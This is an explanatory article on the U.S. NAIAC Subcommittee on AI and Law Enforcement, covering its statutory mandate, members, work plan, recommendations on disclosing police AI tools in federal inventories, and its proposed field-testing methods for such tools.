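# The NAIAC Subcommittee on AI and Law Enforcement: mandate and recommendations

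## What is the Subcommittee, who served on it, and does it still operate?

The Subcommittee on Artificial Intelligence and Law Enforcement is part of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a panel of outside experts that advises the U.S. President on AI. Congress required both bodies in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The Subcommittee began work in August 2023 under Jane Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida. In 2024 its members drafted advice on what police should disclose about their AI tools, how they should test them, and how they should use facial recognition. As of December 2026, the law behind the Subcommittee is still in force, but the government publicly lists no members for it and has scheduled no meetings.

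NAIAC advises on much more than policing. Its thirteen subjects include American competitiveness in AI research, the workforce, international cooperation and legal accountability. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the members, who come from universities, companies, nonprofits and federal laboratories and receive only travel expenses. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards, runs the meetings and keeps the records. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* estimates the annual cost at about $750,000, plus the work of two full-time staff.

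### The mandate in section 5104(e)

Section 5104 of the Act, which stands in the U.S. Code under the heading *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, leaves the chair of NAIAC no choice about having a law enforcement subcommittee: the chair "shall establish" one. Subsection (e) then lists the subjects on which it is to advise the President:

- bias, including whether government authorities that use facial recognition take ethical considerations into account, and whether that use needs further oversight, controls and limits;
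- security of data, including law enforcement's access to data and the protection of that data;
- adoptability, meaning ways for government and industry to take advantage of AI for security or policing while keeping potential abuse in check;
- legal standards, including those that keep the use of AI consistent with privacy, civil rights, civil liberties and disability rights.

Facial recognition is the only technology on the list. The word "adoptability" matters for understanding everything the Subcommittee wrote later, because Congress wanted help bringing AI into police work as well as restraining it.

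The Act became law on January 1, 2021, as part of that year's defense authorization. NIST invited nominations for both bodies in September 2021, due by October 25, according to Biometric Update's *White House wants nominees for AI and facial recognition committees*. The first NAIAC members took their seats in April 2022, with Miriam Vogel of EqualAI as chair, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*. By then, NAIAC's first report to the President and Congress, required by the Act within a year, was already late. The report came out in May 2023, and the Subcommittee started three months later, more than two and a half years after Congress ordered it.

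### The path of a recommendation

Section 5104(e) has the Subcommittee advise the President, but the charter that the Commerce Department filed on September 13, 2024 allows it to do so only "through the Committee". Subcommittees may not give advice or work products directly to the President, the Secretary of Commerce, NIST or the White House's AI office. The full NAIAC must first deliberate on a recommendation and agree to it. The statute's phrase "advice to the President" therefore suggests a more direct role than the Subcommittee has. The members had worked through the full committee from the start, so the charter did not take away a power they had been using.

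A small working group drafted each text, the Subcommittee debated it and voted on it in a public online meeting, and NAIAC then held a second vote. The members cannot meet unless the Designated Federal Officer, a NIST employee, calls or approves the meeting, sets its agenda and attends.

On April 5, 2024, according to NAIAC's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Law Enforcement Subcommittee Meeting Minutes* (2024), the Subcommittee approved proposals on annual public statistics about high-risk AI (tools that can affect people's safety or rights), field tests of police tools, and statewide repositories of body-camera footage for independent researchers. NIST's *NAIAC* (2025), a list of the committee's published work as of January 21, 2025, includes the statistics proposal, dated May 2024, and the field-testing report, dated September 2024. The list doesn't include the body-camera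 proposal or a reason for leaving it out. NAIAC may have rejected the proposal or never considered it.

Even if a recommendation passes both votes, neither section 5104 nor the charter obliges the President or any agency to follow it. It has practical effect only if someone with authority adopts it. For most of the Subcommittee's proposals, that meant the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office whose memos federal agencies must obey. In 2021 Biometric Update expected civil rights advocates to object that nothing required these groups to produce specific policy recommendations. The Subcommittee did produce specific ones, though concern about whether they would be adopted would have been fair.

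### The members

The February 2024 roadmap, which NAIAC (2024) published as *Law Enforcement Subcommittee: Year 1 Report & Roadmap*, names ten members, all with terms from April 2023 to March 2026. Four held university posts:

- Jane Bambauer, University of Florida, who works on law and data;
- Jennifer Eberhardt, Stanford University, a psychologist;
- Farhang Heydari, Vanderbilt Law School;
- Cynthia Rudin, Duke University, a computer scientist.

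Armando Aguilar, assistant chief of the Miami Police Department, was the only member listed with a police post. Esha Bhandari was deputy director of the Speech, Privacy, and Technology Project at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Amanda Ballantyne directed the Technology Institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American trade unions. Rashawn Ray was vice-president and executive director of the AIR Equity Initiative at the American Institutes for Research. The remaining two members were Anthony Bak, head of AI at Palantir, which sells data analysis software to police and other government agencies, and Benji Hutchinson, chief revenue officer of Rank One Computing, which makes facial recognition software.

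The April 2024 minutes list Bambauer as chair. Their record of each vote accounts for nine members, slightly fewer than the roadmap lists, and omits Ballantyne. The six members who attended approved every text put to a vote. Bhandari, Ray and Rudin were absent, so the unanimous votes don't show how the ACLU's member would have voted.

Two members, Bak and Hutchinson, were vendors on a panel that advises on rules for their own products, which raises a reasonable question about conflicts of interest. The charter offers some protection. Members appointed for their personal expertise become special government employees, who file confidential financial disclosures every year and are subject to conflict-of-interest law, while members appointed on behalf of particular interests serve openly as representatives. NAIAC's minutes offer a little evidence of how this worked in practice. Bak and Hutchinson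 both voted for annual public statistics on police use of high-risk AI, which suggests they were not trying to keep that use secret. However, Hutchinson also led the working group on officer training, which was considering a standard certification for facial recognition examiners, who would use the kind of software his employer sold.

Judging by their listed posts, the Subcommittee's members included no judge, prosecutor, public defender or corrections official, although they decided that bail, prisons and parole were within their scope. The Subcommittee also had nobody from a federal police agency, even though it would address much of its advice directly to federal agencies.

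### The roadmap of February 2024

The roadmap was the Subcommittee's first written product. NIST classes it as a non-decisional document, meaning that it set out a plan of work and made no recommendations. It is mainly of interest for how broadly the members defined their subject and how they divided it up.

The Subcommittee defined law enforcement to include any use of AI that influences whom or what to investigate, and where or when. The definition covers all crime, from street crime to white-collar crime and violations of immigration and customs law, as well as decisions on pretrial detention, bail, corrections and parole. It also includes tools that check whether the police work effectively and lawfully, and uses of AI that lead to the collection or disclosure of data, including by private companies that cooperate with police.

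The members' definition of AI was just as broad. They defined it as a machine-based system that, for given objectives, generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. NAIAC had adapted this wording from an international technical standard and from the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy democracies. The members took it to mean that any computer-assisted recommendation, analysis or decision that uses algorithms and automated processes may qualify, and their examples include speed detection. This breadth makes it hard for a vendor to escape scrutiny by calling a product ordinary software. It also puts speed cameras in the same class as software that scores how likely a person is to commit a crime, and no single set of rules could sensibly govern both.

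Hence the need for a sorting principle. The members chose to sort tools by the purpose for which police use them, on the ground that the ethics of a technology often depend on the end it serves and that one technology can serve many ends. License plate readers, for instance, appear both under surveillance, where they record everyone who drives past, and under the investigation of a known suspect, where police use them to follow one car. The ten purposes are:

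1. Detecting events, such as gunshots or insider trading, that may be crimes.
2. Identifying a person from evidence, such as a fingerprint, a voice or DNA.
3. Surveillance of many people across space and time.
4. Investigating a suspect whom police have already identified, for example by analyzing a seized phone.
5. Scoring the risk that someone has committed or will commit a crime, as a basis for action against that person.
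6. Connecting evidence without personal information, for example by matching bullets or recognizing a hotel room in a trafficking image.
7. Allocating resources and managing cases, including forecasts of where crime will occur.
8. Holding police accountable, for example through automated review of body-camera video.
9. Private "pipelines", in which companies or individuals detect possible crimes and pass information to police.
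10. Robotics, including drones.

The eleventh heading is facial recognition, presented as a "special case study". It belongs under identification in the members' own scheme, but they treated it separately because faces are largely unchangeable and visible wherever people go, which raises both the stakes and public concern. Congress had also singled out facial recognition in section 5104(e).

The scheme's categories overlapped. Weapons detection and the analysis of social media posts both appear under event detection and risk scoring. The working arrangements also departed from the scheme almost at once, as the group on identification and surveillance was preparing guidance organized by technology, covering facial recognition, license plate readers, video analytics, gunshot detection and drones. That seems a sensible compromise, because a police chief deciding whether to buy a gunshot detector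 wants guidance on gunshot detectors, and that guidance can still limit the purposes for which they are used.

The roadmap also lists fourteen legal and ethical issues (given as thirteen in the list's introduction). They fall under three questions: whether a tool works, what risks it brings to civil rights and civil liberties, and whether the public has notice, a voice and oversight. Two of the issues are less familiar. One is the combined effect of several AI systems, which may threaten privacy more than the same systems would separately. The other is underuse. The members argued that overly strict limits on AI could mean missed opportunities to deter crime and could push police back toward interrogations, witness accounts and searches by consent, which have civil liberties problems of their own. This concern reflects the "adoptability" part of the mandate. It does not establish that any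 given AI tool is better than the method it replaces, and the members wanted field evaluations to find that out.

Four of the Subcommittee's six planned working groups were active in February 2024. By April the Subcommittee had decided to replace these fixed groups with temporary ones that would each dissolve after finishing or shelving a project.

### From the last meetings to late 2026

The latest known minutes of the Subcommittee are from April 5, 2024. Work continued after that date, because the members responsible for facial recognition were still finalizing their text. NIST's archive list leaves out agendas and minutes, so the Subcommittee could have met later without the meeting being easy to find online.

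The full NAIAC's last known meeting was on January 28, 2025, eight days after President Trump began his second term. NAIAC's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee DRAFT Agenda* (2025) lists one item of business for the hour-long meeting, a report to the new administration. FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump* (2025) reports that the members voted in favor of it.

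The draft of that report, *NAIAC Insights for the Administration of President Donald J. Trump*, has ten focus areas. The tenth is titled "AI in Law Enforcement" but covers criminals who use AI for identity theft, scams, blackmail and stalking (NAIAC, 2025). NAIAC asked for a White House task force to coordinate the federal response and, within a year, publish the best evidence on how likely and how harmful each threat is. It suggested that the task force consider, among other things, giving individuals legal control over their biometric information, acting against illegal robocallers, and regulating tools that generate fake nude images. It also warned of risks to free speech and of overcriminalization. In this part of the draft, NAIAC did not ask for rules on the AI tools that police themselves use or mention the Subcommittee's proposals from the previous year.

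Nextgov/FCW's *AI advisory committee has voted to finalize transition recommendations* (March 2025) cites an unnamed source who said the report would go to NIST and the Secretary of Commerce, then to the White House, with publication expected within days or weeks. The vote may be the January one or a later one. No final version appears to have been published.

No public record shows that the Subcommittee has been abolished, although the administration went on to close many other advisory committees. The Association of American Universities' *National Science Board Dismissals Call Attention to Broader Issue* cites a count by *Nature* of more than 100 terminated committees that had advised science agencies. The Commerce Department ended fourteen of its own on February 28, 2025, and four more expired that September. NAIAC was not one of them. The department's *Federal Advisory Committees*, a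 list still online in September 2026, includes NAIAC without the "terminated" label that the closed committees carry. The law treats NAIAC differently from the fourteen, which were discretionary committees that the Secretary could close on finding that they had served their purpose. Congress required the creation of NAIAC and the Subcommittee by statute and exempted NAIAC from the usual two-year expiry of advisory committees. NAIAC's charter runs for four years, to September 2028.

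The OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, an entry in a database of national AI policies, lists the Subcommittee as "Inactive – initiative complete" and gives 2024 as both its first and last year. The entry deserves limited weight because the starting year is wrong. A standing body required by statute also has no point of completion, so "inactive" is more accurate than "complete".

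It is harder to establish whether the Subcommittee has any members. The ten published terms ran out in March 2026. The charter allows a second consecutive term, but no announcement of renewals or new appointments to the Subcommittee has surfaced. There is also no known report that the government dismissed the members in 2025, though it could have done so quietly, since NAIAC's members serve at the Secretary's discretion. FedScoop reported in January 2025 that the link to NAIAC's member biographies had begun to lead to the White House website, but this is weak evidence of dismissals because links often break after a change of administration. The University of Florida's page about Bambauer now describes her time as chair in the past tense.

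NIST has continued to seek candidates. Its *Request for Nominations for Members to Serve* (2025), published that April, lists NAIAC among ten "existing" committees and invites nominations for NAIAC, the Subcommittee or both. A later NIST bulletin repeats the invitation and adds that NAIAC members may have to advise on topics from America's AI Action Plan, the White House strategy of July 2025. The bulletin mentions innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, but not policing. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, a web page last updated on July 22, 2026, still solicits nominations for both bodies. It names no members but gives an email address for requesting a current list. The Subcommittee therefore has no publicly known members, though some of its seats may be filled.

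The same page shows no scheduled meetings. The charter calls for NAIAC to meet at least twice a year, so if January 2025 was its last meeting, it fell short in 2025 and again in 2026. The Subcommittee's advice cannot move forward without NAIAC's agreement, so even a fully staffed Subcommittee would need a working parent committee, which under the charter must have at least nine members. The last known appointments to NAIAC date from September 2024, when the Secretary of Commerce named Aneesh Chopra, Christopher Howard, Angie Cooper and Beth Cobert for three years, according to ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Department Names New National AI Advisory Committee Members* (2024). Their terms nominally run into September 2027, but those four alone would not meet the nine-member minimum.

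Congress could settle the matter by amending the Act. House Science Committee staff wrote in *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the briefing paper for a January 14 hearing, that the committee would consider legislation to reauthorize the Act. In June the committee took up the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a bill that begins by amending the earlier Act's definitions. The bill is mainly meant to give a legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the NIST office that tests advanced AI models. The committee approved it unanimously, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). No proposal to change section 5104(e) has come to light, so the chair of NAIAC is still legally required to have a law enforcement subcommittee.

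## What did it want the public to be told about police AI?

The Subcommittee's first recommendations concerned the AI use case inventory, a public list that each federal agency must keep of how it uses AI. President Trump created the requirement by executive order in December 2020, and Congress later wrote it into law. In principle, the inventories let anyone see which AI tools a police agency uses, but they were "quite thin", as Subcommittee member Farhang Heydari said in FedScoop's *AI advisory committee wants law enforcement agencies to rethink use case inventory* (2024).

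The Justice Department's 2022 list of AI uses was one page long and had one entry, an FBI system for analyzing crime tips, according to NAIAC's *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory by Limiting the ‘Sensitive Law Enforcement’* (2024). It left out facial recognition, which the FBI had been using in criminal investigations for years. It also omitted its use at the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, and the Marshals Service, although the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported significant use at all three. The department added a few entries in 2023 but still did not list facial recognition by these agencies or license plate readers.

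GAO reviewed the inventories in December 2023 and found incomplete or inaccurate data at 15 agencies, but concluded that the Justice Department had met every requirement. When asked why, GAO explained that the department had deemed the missing programs "sensitive", and the rules let agencies exclude sensitive uses. Nobody outside the department had to review that judgment. The department had followed the rules while telling the public almost nothing, which is why the Subcommittee sought to change the rules. By the time the Subcommittee voted in February 2024, the department had begun to add entries, including the FBI's use of Rekognition, Amazon's software for analyzing images and video.

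### The "sensitive law enforcement" exception

The exception came from the Federal Chief Information Officers Council (CIO Council), a body of senior government technology officials. Its guidance let agencies exclude uses that they could not release "practically" or consistently with law and policy, including policy on "sensitive law-enforcement" interests. The Subcommittee asked the CIO Council and OMB to replace this with a much narrower rule:

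- Every police use of AI begins with "a strong presumption in favor of public disclosure".
- An agency may withhold only information that would substantially undermine ongoing investigations, or that would put officers or members of the public at risk. Specific operational details and investigative tactics are the examples given.
- An agency may not use the exception to hide, in general terms, that a technology exists and when officers may deploy it.
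- An agency must document each decision to withhold information, obtain its Chief AI Officer's approval, and be subject to oversight.

An obvious objection is that publishing inventories could help criminals. The members accepted that police can legitimately keep some information secret, but they distinguished the details of an investigation from the existence of a tool. They took this distinction, and most of the wording of the two grounds for secrecy, from the American Law Institute's principles on policing. They made the test slightly stricter by requiring that the information "would" cause the harm described, where the Institute's notes say "could".

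The argument for disclosure is convincing for facial recognition and license plate readers. Most people assume that the FBI uses facial recognition, and the FBI had published a privacy assessment of its system in 2019, so criminals would have learned nothing new from an inventory entry. The members went further and wrote that it was hard to imagine any police tool whose existence needed to stay secret. Software for breaking into phones or computers might be one, because suspects who learn of a new method can change their habits.

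The recommendation is not quite clear about whether an agency may conceal that a tool exists. Read literally, it never allows this. But Bambauer, the chair, told FedScoop that an agency could use the exception if it documented why a technology was so sensitive that revealing "its use at all" would compromise something very important. Her version is easier to defend, but it depends on who judges the agency's reasons. The Chief AI Officer works for the same agency, and the recommendation doesn't say who should provide the additional oversight.

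### The "common commercial products" exception

In a companion recommendation published the same month, the Subcommittee addressed a second gap in the inventories. The CIO Council had told agencies to leave out AI "embedded within common commercial products", such as word processors and map navigation systems. But many companies also buy facial recognition software and license plate readers, so an agency could read the exception as covering those too. According to FedScoop, agencies often left license plate readers out of their inventories for this reason.

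NAIAC's *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory by Limiting the ‘Common Commercial Products’* (2024) proposed that the exception should not apply to police uses that affect rights or safety. Whether the exception applies would depend on what police use a tool for, not on whether anyone can buy it. An agency that built a crime prediction model in Microsoft Excel would have to list it, but an agency that used Excel for its budget would not. The members had also sorted tools by purpose in their roadmap, but the approach works better here because the inventory is already a list of uses.

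The members mistakenly wrote that the phrase "common commercial products" did not appear to be used elsewhere in federal law. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 uses nearly the same phrase, with the same two examples, in its definition of an AI system. OMB's current director, Russell Vought (2025), quotes that definition in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The exception therefore had a firmer legal basis than the members supposed, though their case for narrowing it does not depend on this.

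### A published policy for each high-risk tool

An inventory entry can tell the public that an agency has facial recognition without telling them whether an agent may use it to identify a protester. The Subcommittee's third recommendation of February 2024 was meant to supply that information. NAIAC's *Require Public Use Policies for High-Risk AI* (2024) asked OMB, or another suitable part of the executive branch, to make police agencies write a use policy for each high-risk tool and publish it if the tool belongs in the inventory. Each policy should cover at least:

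- what the technology is and what it is for;
- the purposes and offenses for which officers may and may not use it;
- the legal and evidentiary standard for each permitted use, whether a supervisor or court must approve it first, and internal reporting requirements;
- who may use the tool, and what training they need;
- what data the agency collects, buys or analyzes with it, how the agency limits accidental collection, and when and how it deletes the data;
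- when officers may use the data for further investigation or put it in a database, and when the agency may share data or receive it from others;
- whether and how officers must document each use, and what supervisors must review.

The members presented this as a small addition to what agencies already had to do. OMB's draft rules required agencies to weigh the risks and benefits of a high-risk tool, and an agency can hardly do that without deciding how officers will use it. Police departments already use written manuals, and a lack of written policy can count against them in court. The federal government had also required policies before, such as from departments that bought body cameras with federal grants. The members hoped that publication would help small departments by letting them borrow from the policies of larger ones.

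For nearly all of the required contents, an agency must state a position but may choose what it is. A policy that allowed facial recognition searches for any offense, without a supervisor's approval, would satisfy the recommendation. The required contents also do not include penalties for officers who break the policy. Publishing even a permissive policy is still useful, because people can object to its rules and defense lawyers can check whether officers followed them. The larger weakness is that an agency able to keep a tool off the inventory as "sensitive" could also keep the policy secret, so this recommendation depended heavily on the success of the first.

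### Annual usage reports and the Miami figure

In early 2024, members of the Subcommittee visited Aguilar's department, the Miami police, and asked how many times a year it used facial recognition. The answer was "around 40", according to FedScoop's *How often do law enforcement agencies use high-risk AI?* Bambauer said the number changed her impression of the technology, since she saw little sign in it that police were tracking everyone everywhere. She added that, conversely, a tool that seems harmless might look different once people knew how often police used it.

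The visit helped persuade the Subcommittee that agencies should do more than list their tools. NAIAC's *Require Public Summary Reporting on Use of High-Risk AI* (May 2024) called for police agencies to publish an annual report on each high-risk tool as part of the inventory. The report would describe the technology and state how many times the agency used it, in what context and for what purpose, and how many people in each role used it. It would also include the total annual cost, with any part covered by grants or private donations, and the same usage figures for work done on behalf of other agencies.

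The Justice Department would set the detailed requirements, which would vary by tool. For facial recognition, the recommendation suggests counting searches by type of offense, source of the image (such as a cell phone, a private surveillance camera or a public camera) and role of the person searching. For gunshot detection, it suggests reporting where the sensors are, how many alerts they produced and how many investigations followed. For software that helps agencies allocate officers or other resources, it suggests reporting which areas were affected, how often the software was used and what kinds of decisions were made.

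Bak, the member from Palantir, described the reports as a "gut check" on whether agencies follow their own policies. If a policy limits facial recognition to violent crime and the report shows hundreds of searches for shoplifting, anyone can see that the agency broke its policy. The use policies and usage reports are much more valuable together, because the public needs the policy to know which uses are improper and the figures to know whether any occurred.

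The Miami figure is a good argument for such reports, but a count of searches reveals little about their results. If police ran 40 searches, the figure would be 40 whether they identified the right person every time or five of the searches led to the arrest of an innocent person. The Subcommittee's proposed breakdown would show what kinds of crime police were investigating, but it has no entry for wrong matches or for arrests that followed a match. The omission is curious because the suggested report on gunshot detection does include the investigations that followed alerts.

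Some of these figures would be hard to collect. Police may never learn that a match was wrong if they drop the lead, and an arrest usually rests on more than one piece of evidence. But an agency could at least count the searches that returned a possible match, the arrests that followed, and the cases in which it later cleared the person. The Subcommittee addressed accuracy separately in its advice on field tests, but those take place before an agency fully adopts a tool, so they would not replace a yearly record of mistakes in ordinary use.

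One of two practical objections raised at the Subcommittee's April 2024 meeting was the burden on police. Bak said the reports should be a "very low lift", since the systems that track AI use ought to produce the statistics easily, and Hutchinson agreed that the task was not overly complex. Both were vendors, so they were well placed to know what such software can record. The recommendation cites public web pages on which Flock Safety, a maker of license plate readers, already shows usage figures for several police departments. A search log is easy to total, but only if officers enter the type of offense each time. Nobody appears to have estimated the cost for agencies with older systems.

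The other objection was that records would differ between agencies. Hutchinson thought this was the harder problem because local, state and federal agencies have different systems and many separate data-sharing agreements. According to NAIAC's minutes, members also asked whether the agencies' Chief AI Officers should set the reporting standards. Under the final text, the Justice Department would set them, and agencies would use the offense definitions from the National Incident-Based Reporting System, which the FBI already uses for crime statistics.

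That would make the offense categories consistent, but it would not settle what counts as one use. An officer who submits five photos of the same suspect might have made one search or five, and a license plate reader runs continuously. It is also unclear whether either agency would have to report a search that a state agency ran for a federal agent, because OMB's rules bind only federal agencies.

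### What OMB adopted

OMB issued memo M-24-10 on March 28, 2024, a month after the first three recommendations. The memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), required agencies to list each AI use at least once a year, post a public version of the list, and identify the uses that affect rights or safety. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies were exempt. On April 3, 2025, OMB replaced the memo with M-25-21 (Vought, 2025), which kept the annual inventory but dropped some of the disclosure rules.

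Some of what followed resembles the Subcommittee's advice, but no known source credits the Subcommittee for it. OMB had already proposed fuller reporting on high-risk AI in a November 2023 draft, before the Subcommittee made any recommendations. When OMB published the final memo, its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) explained the changes as responses to public comments.

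OMB partly met the recommendation on the "sensitive" exception. Its *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (August 2024) allowed an agency to withhold a use from that year's inventory only if disclosure would conflict with law or government-wide policy, such as the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. The agency had to justify its decision, and it could not cite the public's lack of contact with the tool or withhold a use to avoid embarrassment. If only some details were secret, it had to publish the rest. M-24-10 also required agencies to publish aggregate figures on the uses they withheld.

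These rules were considerably stricter than the one that had let the Justice Department file a single page, but they still fell short of the recommendation. The Freedom of Information Act gives police more grounds for secrecy than the Subcommittee's two, because it protects some investigative techniques as well as ongoing cases and people's safety. OMB also did not require the Chief AI Officer to approve each decision to withhold information. When commenters argued that public inventories could help malicious actors, OMB replied that agencies already had procedures for deciding what to release, which left most of the judgment to them.

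The current rules require agencies to disclose less about the AI uses they withhold. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) keeps the list of unacceptable reasons for withholding a use and the duty to publish whatever is not secret. But agencies now have to state on the reporting form only whether they want to withhold a use, and no longer why. M-25-21 also dropped the requirement for aggregate figures on withheld uses. Agencies must still publish some figures if they have waived a safety rule for a secret tool, but otherwise the public may not learn even how many uses are missing.

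The inventories exclude tools that form part of a national security system. Commenters warned OMB in 2023 that agencies might use this label to shield policing and immigration tools. OMB answered that the President's order had excluded such systems from the memo and that federal law limits what qualifies. The Subcommittee's recommendations did not address this way of keeping tools secret.

The Subcommittee's recommendation on the "commercial products" exception has largely been met. The 2024 instructions had no general exclusion for common commercial products and covered AI embedded in other software. The 2025 instructions let agencies report 20 everyday uses collectively, such as sorting email and unlocking a phone with a face scan, but require them to list any "high-impact" use individually, even if it involves an ordinary commercial product. This is close to the purpose test that the Subcommittee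 proposed. One possible gap is that the 20 uses include "generating first drafts of documents". An agency might place AI-written investigative reports under that heading if it did not consider them high-impact.

The recommendation on use policies has not been met. Neither memo requires a separate use policy for each high-risk police tool, and the 2025 inventory form has no field for a link to one. M-25-21 directs agencies to develop a policy on acceptable uses of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The public would not learn from such a general policy when an agent may run a facial recognition search.

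Neither M-24-10 nor the later documents adopted the Subcommittee's proposal for usage reports. M-24-10 could hardly have done so, since it came out eight days before the Subcommittee voted on the proposal. The 2025 form covers a tool's purpose, vendor, data and outputs, but not how often the agency used it, for which offenses, on whose behalf, or what it cost. M-25-21 requires the impact assessment for each high-impact tool to include a summary of costs, but the inventory records only whether the agency has completed an assessment.

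OMB has also weakened its requirements for public notice, which served the same purpose as the Subcommittee's recommendations, though the Subcommittee did not recommend it separately. M-24-10 required the inventory entry for a high-risk tool to explain in plain language how the tool worked, subject to protections for sensitive police information. Agencies also had to notify people when AI led to an adverse decision about them, though they could delay the notice in a criminal investigation, for example until shortly before trial. M-25-21's minimum practices include neither rule, but OMB's 2025 instructions still call for plain language in the inventories where appropriate.

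The inventories have grown. The Justice Department reported more than 300 uses for 2025, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, up from one on its 2022 page. The Department of Veterans Affairs had the most high-impact uses, followed by the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security. Law enforcement was among the most common categories government-wide. The totals include planned, trial and retired uses, so they overstate how many tools officers currently have. They also can't show whether a department has listed every tool it should.

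The duty to publish remains in force in late 2026. The Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence Use Cases Inventory*, which the department renamed to follow an executive order of September 29, still describes a requirement to list "non-classified and non-sensitive" uses. One department's web page doesn't override OMB's instructions, but the wording suggests that sensitivity is still a reason to omit uses.

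How much an agency must disclose about a listed tool depends on how it classifies the tool. M-25-21 presumes that many police uses are high-impact, including facial recognition, crime forecasts and the tracking of vehicles over time. An agency can rebut the presumption by finding that the AI's output is not a "principal basis" for a decision. Agencies across the government did this for 110 uses in 2025. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that the standard was "extremely narrow", and the computer scientist Sorelle Friedler, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, said it could serve as a loophole. The standard was already in M-24-10, so it did not originate with the Trump administration. It matters particularly for policing because an agency that treats a facial recognition match as only a lead can argue that the match was never the principal basis for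 an arrest. The agency would still have to list the tool, but it could skip the questions about testing, monitoring and appeals.

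## How did it want police to test AI tools?

The Subcommittee proposed that police departments field-test an AI tool before fully adopting it, to find out whether it helps. A field test measures how the tool performs in real police work compared with work done without it. NAIAC's *Findings and Recommendation* (2024), which the full committee approved that September, contains three recommendations on field tests and a checklist for planning one.

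The members complained that police often have to rely on tests from "relatively sterile conditions", and that some of the vendors' results haven't been independently verified. Unverified results can lead a department to trust a poor tool or dismiss a useful one. For example, the developer of a scanner that detects weapons in bags can test it on bags with known contents. At a real checkpoint, officers learn whether an alert was right only if the law allows them to search the bag and they search it well enough to find a weapon. If they never open the bags that the scanner clears, they can't know how many weapons it missed.

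Laboratory tests also leave out what officers do with a result. A tool might identify the right suspect every time and still be no help if detectives would have found the same person without it.

### The three recommendations

The Subcommittee first wanted OMB to recommend that federal police agencies carry out field tests with four elements:

- transparency about the process and the results;
- a baseline, meaning a measurement of how police operate without the tool;
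- an identified testing method;
- meaningful metrics of the greatest relevance to the community.

An agency could skip the test if another agency had already field-tested the tool under the same use policy and in "substantially similar conditions". This waiver would spare agencies a lot of duplicate work, but similar conditions may be hard to find. *Relationship between crime information centers and crime* found that four Baltimore police intelligence centers that followed the same model had mixed effects on crime from district to district. If results vary that much within one city, a test in Miami is weak evidence of how a tool would work for a rural sheriff. The waiver also doesn't mention software versions, so an agency could rely on a test of a version that the vendor has since replaced.

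The second recommendation was that OMB require agencies to publish their test plans and results, even for tools they decide not to use. This is probably the most valuable of the three. If agencies publish only their successes, tools look better than they are, and other departments keep buying ones that failed. But the text sets no deadline for publishing the plan. An agency that published its plan and results together could change its metrics after seeing the data without outsiders knowing.

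Finally, the Subcommittee wanted federal money for tests by state and local police, whom OMB's rules do not bind. The White House would direct NIST and the Justice Department to set up a program of coordinated tests at several sites. AI companies would propose tests, police agencies would opt in, and the program would help pay for equipment, technical support and researchers.

The advice became milder over successive drafts. NAIAC's April 2024 draft included an option for Congress to withhold block grants from state and local police unless they field-tested every AI tool that affects people's rights. Another option called for at least two independent research teams. By July, the draft had dropped the conditional grants but still offered a choice between grants for independent testing and the program of company proposals. The final version kept the company proposals and did not require the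 researchers to be independent. The lack of that requirement is a weakness in a program where vendors propose the tests, especially since the members had complained about unverified vendor results.

Both drafts also asked OMB to promote the Subcommittee's own checklist. The final version instead asks OMB to promote the four elements and presents the checklist as an example. OMB could have accepted this more easily, since it would not have had to endorse a particular form. But the four elements are also easier for an agency to satisfy, because identifying even a weak testing method counts.

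### The checklist and its six methods

A department first describes the tool and marks its intended uses. The options are "other" and nine of the ten purposes in the Subcommittee's roadmap, all but private pipelines. The department then records the main limits from its use policy, and whether officers will use the tool's output to justify a search, a seizure or a warrant application. It also links to its AI impact assessment. The policy limits help determine which cases belong in the test. If a policy allows facial recognition only for violent crime, results from shoplifting cases are of little use.

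The next step is to establish a baseline. The April draft asked how the department does the work without the tool. The final version asks what officers will do, stop doing or do differently once they have it. This is less direct, but it may reveal side effects, such as detectives interviewing fewer witnesses because they expect video to identify the suspect.

The department then chooses the most rigorous testing method it can manage. From weakest to strongest, the six methods are:

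1. A matched case study compares one or more cases in which police used the tool with similar cases in which they did not. There are usually very few cases, and they may differ in ways that nobody recorded.
2. A pre/post test compares results before and after the tool arrives. Anything else that changes at the same time can distort the comparison. The Subcommittee gave the example of a department that introduces a tool in December 2019, just before the pandemic.
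3. A difference-in-differences test adds a jurisdiction that does not adopt the tool. If clearance rates rise by eight percentage points in the city with the tool and by five in the other, the estimated effect is three points. This goes wrong if the two places were already changing in different ways, or if the tool affects both.
4. A staggered rollout brings the tool to different precincts or departments at different times, so those still waiting serve as the comparison. The precincts may be dissimilar, and officers may pass on what they learn from the tool to colleagues who don't have it.
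5. A randomized controlled trial assigns cases or officers by chance to work with or without the tool. It fails if keen officers can choose their own group. It may also be unethical to withhold a promising tool from a serious case.
6. A blind randomized trial also keeps officers from knowing whether a recommendation came from the AI tool or from the usual source, so their opinion of AI can't affect how they act on it. Officers may still guess the source.

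Too small a sample can spoil any of the six.

The explanatory note in the final version mistakenly says that the methods run from most to least rigorous, but the table lists them from least to most. A department that relied on the note would conclude that a matched case study was the best test. The April draft had the order right.

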